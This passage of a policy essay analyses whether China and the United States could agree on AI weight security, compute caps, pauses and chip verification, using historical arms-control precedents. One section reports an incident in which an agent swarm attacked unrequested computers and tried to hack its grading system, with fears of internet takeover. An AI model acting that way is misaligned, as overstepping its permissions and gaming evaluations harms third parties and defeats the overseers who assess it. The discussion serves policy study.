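In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement contained no accusation, although the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers the year before and was threatening sanctions. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups fell, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. Either government could accept a similar sentence about model weights with little loss of face, but neither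 could easily tell whether the other was keeping to it.

### Nuclear locks as a precedent

The United States set a precedent for helping a rival guard something dangerous when it explained its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons in Europe. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, so they explained the principle openly, including in a speech that December by John McNaughton, a Pentagon official. Soviet engineers could use the idea without accepting American equipment or admitting that anything was wrong with their own.

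When Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in the locks on American nuclear warheads in the 1990s, the Clinton administration decided not to share the technology. Engineers build newer locks deep into the warhead, so explaining one could reveal how the warhead works. American and Chinese laboratories did cooperate on guarding nuclear materials, and gave a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which ended that cooperation.

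RAND's levels and the draft SL5 standard resemble the 1962 speech because Chinese engineers can read them and use what they like without asking. Supplying security hardware would be more like handing over a modern lock. At SL5, developers should buy hardware only from extremely reliable suppliers or make it themselves, and Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain back doors, so each country would have to build its own. The comparison is also limited because some AI developers publish their model weights, whereas nobody gave away warheads during the Cold War.

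### Proving that weights are safe

Neither government could easily prove to the other that its developers' weights are secure, because each suspects the other of being the thief. RAND advises developers at SL4 to treat the sensitive details of their security systems as secrets. Suppose a developer has four independent layers of defence and an attacker has a 1 in 5 chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all four is 1 in 625. If the attacker learns from an inspection how to defeat two of them, the chance rises to 1 in 25. Arms control inspections involve the same trade-off between verification and secrecy, but it is severe here because the secrets inspectors might learn are what protect the weights.

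Each government could instead name the security level it expects of its developers and the domestic body that audits them. Outsiders would also notice some failures, as they did in 2023, when someone leaked a Meta model and anyone could find the weights online. But a spy agency that stole a model would keep quiet about it, so the absence of public leaks shows at most that criminals have not succeeded.

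An end to open releases would be far easier to check, because anyone with an internet connection can see whether a company has published a model. The request that Beijing could accept is thus hard to verify, and the one that is easy to verify is the one it would most resist. The six tests give these scores for Beijing:

| Request | Rank | Authorship | Symmetry | Publicity | Reversibility | Exposure | Total |
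|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard closed models against criminals, in a joint text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, as Bessent described it | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Let the other side inspect the security | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Stop publishing powerful open weights | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Test a powerful model, then wait before publishing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

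An end to open releases scores 1 for rank because China leads in open models, and 1 for symmetry because a rule for both countries would mainly affect Chinese companies. The same measure would score only about 3 for Washington, which would have proposed it and whose strongest models are already closed. Beijing's total leaves out the lost business that Webster describes, which belongs under material cost.

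The last row assumes that Washington adopts what Z.ai did voluntarily with GLM-5.3. A delay of a few weeks gives banks and power grid owners time to fix the flaws a model can find. It doesn't reduce the danger from a model that helps people make biological weapons, because that danger is the same a month later.

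## Limiting computing power or slowing development

A developer that waits a few weeks before publishing a model can spend those weeks training a stronger one. People who think AI is advancing too fast therefore want to limit the training itself. The measures they propose would affect the ranking of the United States and China in different ways:

| Measure | What it does | Effect on the ranking |
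|---|---|---|
| Cap per training run | Nobody may use more than an agreed number of operations to train one model | Leaves it open; the leader stops at the limit and the follower can catch up |
| Cap on total chips | Each country may own only an agreed amount of computing power | Equal caps lead towards parity; a ratio fixes the follower's place |
| Declaration of data centres | Each country lists its large sites and the chips in them | Publishes the ranking without fixing it |
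| Limit on capability | Nobody may build a model above an agreed level of ability | Leaves it open, like a cap per training run |
| Pause | Everybody stops training stronger models on the same day | Fixes it for as long as the pause lasts |

A pause would hold everyone at their current level, while an equal cap would set the same limit for all. American proposals often call for "pacing", a vaguer term for choosing how fast AI develops. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows how this would work, so opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting things they do not want. Critics in Beijing or Washington can likewise attack the most humiliating version of a vague request.

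Caps on individual training runs are the most precise of these measures. Developers usually estimate the size of a run by counting six operations per parameter for each training token. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. V3's training run was about 3.3 times that limit.

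A cap on computing power also gets weaker with time, because developers learn to get the same results with less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, 10 units of computing power two years from now would achieve as much as 80 units today. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each would have to defend a new concession at home every time.

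### Three caps compared

Suppose country A has 5 units of computing power, country B has 1, and both double their computing power every nine months. The gap is realistic, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that, of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, the United States had about three quarters and China about 15 percent. Without an agreement, A would continue to have five times as much computing power as B indefinitely.

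| Cap | What happens to A | What happens to B | Who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit each | Gives up 4 of its 5 units, or 80 percent | Stops growing at once | A |
| 5 units for A, 1 for B | Stops growing | Stops growing, with a fifth of A's power | B |
| 10 units each | Reaches the cap after 9 months | Reaches the cap after about 30 months | Probably A, once its critics do the sum |

A country reaches a cap after 9 × log₂(cap ÷ present amount) months. For B and a cap of 10, that is 9 × 3.32, or about 30 months. A reaches the cap 21 months earlier and waits there while B catches up. Raising the cap to 20 or 100 doesn't shorten this wait, which depends only on how far ahead A was at the start. A higher cap makes the wait start later, perhaps after the leaders who signed have left office.

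The 5:1 ratio would leave B no worse off relative to A than having no agreement. B might still refuse because it expects to grow faster than A, or because it won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

Export controls on chips complicate the equal cap. If they slow B so that its computing power doubles only every 18 months, B needs five years to reach 10 units. When A reaches 10, B has only 1.4, so A has seven times as much computing power under an agreement that treats them as equals. Beijing would want to know what happens to the chip controls before it signed an equal cap.

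### The naval ratios of 1922

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, Japan accepted a limit that ranked its fleet below those of the United States and Britain. After the First World War all three countries were building battleships that they could hardly afford, and the navy took about a third of Japan's national budget. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, astonished a conference in Washington by naming the ships that each country should scrap. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each.

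Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total instead of 60. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific had to be one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and at 60 percent, 1.67 times. American codebreakers had read a telegram in which Tokyo allowed its delegates to settle for 60 if they had to, so Hughes could wait. In exchange for accepting 60 percent, Japan kept its new battleship Mutsu, and the Americans and British promised not to fortify bases such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong any further.

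The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought this a good bargain, because Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. The delegation's naval adviser, Katō Kanji, is said to have declared that for him the war with America started that day. Others came to share his anger:

- In 1924 the US Congress barred Japanese immigrants, and many Japanese saw the ratio as part of the same racial contempt.
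- In 1930 a treaty signed in London held Japan to about 60 percent of American heavy cruisers, though to nearly 70 percent of smaller warships overall. Katō Kanji, by then head of the naval staff, resigned in protest. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had accepted the terms and later died of the wound.
- In 1931 the former codebreaker Herbert Yardley revealed that the Americans had been reading Japan's telegrams in 1921. His book sold well in Japan.
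- In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty two years later.
- In January 1936 Japan walked out of another conference in London, after the United States and Britain rejected its demand for a "common upper limit" that would be the same for all three.

Scholars disagree about how much the ratio mattered. Sadao Asada, who studied the Japanese navy's records, described how 60 percent became a symbol of inferiority for the officers around Katō Kanji. The political scientist Steven Ward argues that the refusal of equal status helped turn Japan against the international order. Emily Goldman, another political scientist, puts more weight on the agreements about East Asia that accompanied the 1922 treaty. Those agreements collapsed after the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931. Appeals to honour also served the interests of naval officers who wanted a bigger budget.

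Resentment alone probably did not end the treaty, since Japan kept to the battleship ratio for more than a decade and left only when it was expanding in China. But leaving did not serve Japan's material interests. Japanese planners hoped to make up for American numbers with giant battleships, but in 1940 the US Congress passed a single law expanding the American fleet by about 70 percent, and Japan could not match that.

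Americans have also resented being held to a lower limit. In 1972 the first agreement on strategic arms allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States, although the Americans had more bombers and warheads. Senator Henry Jackson then persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union had.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had about nine. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to a UN commission. It was to take effect in stages:

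1. A new international authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium.
2. The authority would take over the mines and plants that could supply a bomb, and its inspectors would look for secret ones.
3. It would see to it that any country breaking the rules was punished, and no great power could use its UN veto to prevent this.
4. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

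The Soviet government thought this order of events would preserve the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and a UN majority friendly to Washington would have great influence over deciding when the controls were good enough. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would still know how to build more, while the Soviet Union would not.

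Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls. The United States would have lost its advantage without learning whether the Soviets were secretly building a bomb, which they were. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the Americans exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll in front of invited foreign observers. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security Council was certain. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear bomb in August 1949.

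A politer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway concluded that he was determined to have one. The plan is still a useful comparison for AI because China would see the same defect in a pause. American companies would keep their stronger models and the knowledge of how to make them, while their Chinese competitors would have to stop before they had either.

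### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

The essay that Anthropic's head published on 12 September 2026 combined a slowdown with an explicit plan to keep China behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which specialists call recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. The essay proposed three steps:

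1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting and would not sacrifice the American lead. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay asked Washington to continue chip controls and to act against smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

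The essay called for China to agree to a slowdown and also recommended slowing China down without its agreement. These demands are consistent from an American point of view, because a leader can slow down safely only if nobody is close behind, but they look contradictory from Beijing. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected to the combination in the People's Daily Online article.

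The Foreign Ministry's short reply complained of "fearmongering" and did not discuss the plan. The Global Times editorial was much harsher. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's development and keep China out of AI governance. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

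It is less clear whether the Commerce Ministry was responding to the essay. Stan reports that the ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", while ABC News connects the ministry's remarks that week to the American accusations of distillation. If ABC News is right, Beijing's official answer to Amodei was little more than Guo's few sentences, and the government left the harsher attack to a newspaper.

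Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that both the Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who opposed it aimed to contain China. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability". But The News International also notes that the new Chinese safety framework covers recursive self-improvement, so the two sides agree about at least one of the dangers in the essay.

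The episode is poor evidence about face alone, because the essay also threatened China's supply of chips, and any government would object to that threat, however polite.

### New proposals in November and a milder reply

Later American proposals contained less about China. On 23 November Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted all developers to accept limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain value.

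A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea of limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes restricting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

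A limit set relative to human performance does not rank countries, so Beijing would find it easier to accept than a limit designed to preserve the American lead. The countries could still quarrel about rank when measuring perplexity (how well a model predicts text), because somebody has to choose the text, and a Chinese model might do worse on a test made mostly of English. A model could also stay within the limit and still be dangerous, because perplexity does not measure abilities such as hacking a bank.

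Anthropic's next proposal came on the same day as OpenAI's statement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested five principles for American law:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier

In the essay, Amodei still wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He then seemed to soften this position. The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as saying "yes, we should do it" about a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", although he thought the chances were very low. The statements are partly consistent, since one of his objections to a pause was that authoritarian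 states might build powerful AI first, which a verified global pause would prevent.

On 8 December a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about these comments. Spokesperson Mao Ning said that governments must judge the right level of regulation and promptly improve measures to keep AI from "getting out of control". She called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus. She made no accusations and neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

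The milder tone fits the idea that the form of a request matters, because Amodei's new comment treated China as a participant. But diplomacy could also explain it, since Trump and Xi had met twice since Guo's reply and both governments wanted good relations before the G20 summit in Miami. Mao's answer also required no concession from Beijing, because Washington had not offered a pause.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the United States should pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe could take many years, far longer than the American lead. In Kydd's model this could work, because a government that wanted to exploit its rival would be unlikely to give up its lead. But Lifland would also have the United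 States resume development and try to slow China down if the talks failed, and Chinese negotiators who knew this would see the pause as carrying a threat.

### Washington's own refusals

The US government has rejected global limits more plainly than China's has. According to Qi, after Trump dismissed a slowdown in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US would lose its competitive edge to China under a moratorium, and Bessent said staying ahead of China was important. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

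These refusals would make a later change of policy awkward, but the American public might forgive it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The poll had no question about an agreement with China, however, and an opponent could describe the same slowdown as a surrender to Beijing.

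In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, urged the two governments to use their September talks to discuss moderating the speed of AI, without expecting a treaty. Either government could agree to develop tools or hold a discussion without committing to a limit, so accepting such a request would carry much less risk to its standing.

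### Trading chips for safety

China's own request is that the United States stop restricting Chinese computing power. Singer writes that the Chinese officials at the 2024 Geneva talks mainly wanted export controls lifted. Under a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would relax its controls on AI chips and Beijing would accept stronger safety measures.

Singer thinks Washington should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. There are several arguments on that side:

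- A chip works for years, while a promise can lapse, so China could keep the payment and drop the measure.
- More chips would help Chinese developers build stronger models, which could add to the danger that the deal was meant to reduce. Anthropic argued in a statement in 2025 that the real risk to American leadership was filling Chinese data centres with American chips that China cannot make.
- If safety has a price, Beijing has a reason to hold back measures that it would otherwise take for its own protection.

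Supporters can answer that Beijing would find it easier to defend an exchange than a one-sided concession. Selling the chips in yearly instalments would also give China a continuing reason to comply, because Washington could stop deliveries if China broke its word.

Delivering the chips in instalments would meet the objection about lapsed promises, but it would create the kind of dependence that Beijing avoided when it held back imports of Nvidia's H200. Suppose a safety measure is worth −1 to Beijing and the American chips are worth +2, so Beijing accepts at +1. If fear of a cutoff and better Chinese chips reduce the value of the American chips to +0.5, the total is −0.5 and Beijing refuses. The offer was therefore probably worth more to Beijing in 2024 than it is now. The best argument against the offer is still the fear that it would strengthen Chinese models, especially if nobody can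 check the safety measure.

### Checking how chips are used

Any cap needs inspection, and some of that can already be done from outside the data centre. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment of a site that size. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40 percent of that, the site can complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Outsiders can therefore estimate a data centre's capacity, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

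Locating individual chips is harder. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software to show customers where their chips are.

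Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing without reading a company's secrets. Researchers have designed a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. During training, the chips or devices attached to them record short digital fingerprints of the model's weights at regular intervals.
2. The developer declares how it trained the model and how much computing power it used.
3. Inspectors choose some segments of the training at random.
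4. A secure computer that both sides trust repeats those segments and compares the fingerprints.
5. The inspectors learn only whether they match.

If a developer falsified 50 segments and inspectors repeated 5 percent of all segments, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. But chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so an honest repetition may not match exactly. The developer could also leave a secret training run off the records, so inspectors would have to account for all the chips too.

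In 2025 a group of researchers led by Mauricio Baker compared six ways to verify an international agreement, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. They found the methods promising but noted that most of the technology still had to be built or tested against cheats. As of late 2026 the position is about as follows:

| Task | What is possible |
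|---|---|
| Find a very large data centre | Possible with satellites and records of power use |
| Find where a chip is | Possible in principle for chips with the right software, if the owner cooperates |
| Count the chips already sold | Only roughly, because of smuggling and resale |
| Confirm the size of a training run | Researchers have tested parts of the method on small models; no two rival states have used it |
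| Find small hidden groups of chips | No reliable method |

The draft treaty of 2025 would deal with hidden chips by moving every group of more than about 16 H100s into monitored sites. Two ordinary servers hold that many, so inspectors would have to enter thousands of companies and universities. The treaty would take effect in stages, beginning with a search for existing chips.

Neither government would trust the other's monitoring devices, so the two countries would have to design the devices together and let each side take some apart. They could begin that work before agreeing on any cap.

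### Whether an equal cap would be refused

The scores below are for the six tests, assuming the two governments write the text together and apply it to both countries. The last column gives the total for Washington.

| Request | Rank | Authorship | Symmetry | Publicity | Reversibility | Exposure | Total for Beijing | Total for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
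| Equal cap per training run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Equal cap on total chips | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 5:1 ratio of chips | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Limit on capability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Pause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Equal limits score 1 for both rank and symmetry in Washington, because they end the American lead and bind American companies first. The ratio and the pause preserve that lead, so Washington would lose less face by accepting them than Beijing would. A declaration of data centres has the lowest combined total, although an enemy could use the list to choose targets in a war. Amodei's September plan scores about 10 for Beijing. The naval ratio of 1922 scores about 8 for Tokyo, which accepted it in return for limits on American and British bases.

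Careful drafting alone would not make the United States accept an equal cap. Suppose the safety gain is worth 3 to the United States, losing its lead is a material loss of 5, and refusing is worth 0. Accepting is then worth 3 − 5 = −2, even if nobody in America sees it as yielding. The total for China could be positive, because China would not reach the cap for years. It would turn negative if chip controls continued or if Beijing thought the inspectors were spies. The United States and Britain similarly rejected Japan's proposed "common upper limit" in 1936, when they were ahead.

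The United States has agreed to equal arms limits with a rival that had already caught up. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a limit of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers for each side. By then both countries had thousands of nuclear warheads. An equal cap on AI might also become acceptable to the United States once it has little lead left, but by then it and its rival may have already built the systems the cap was meant to prevent.
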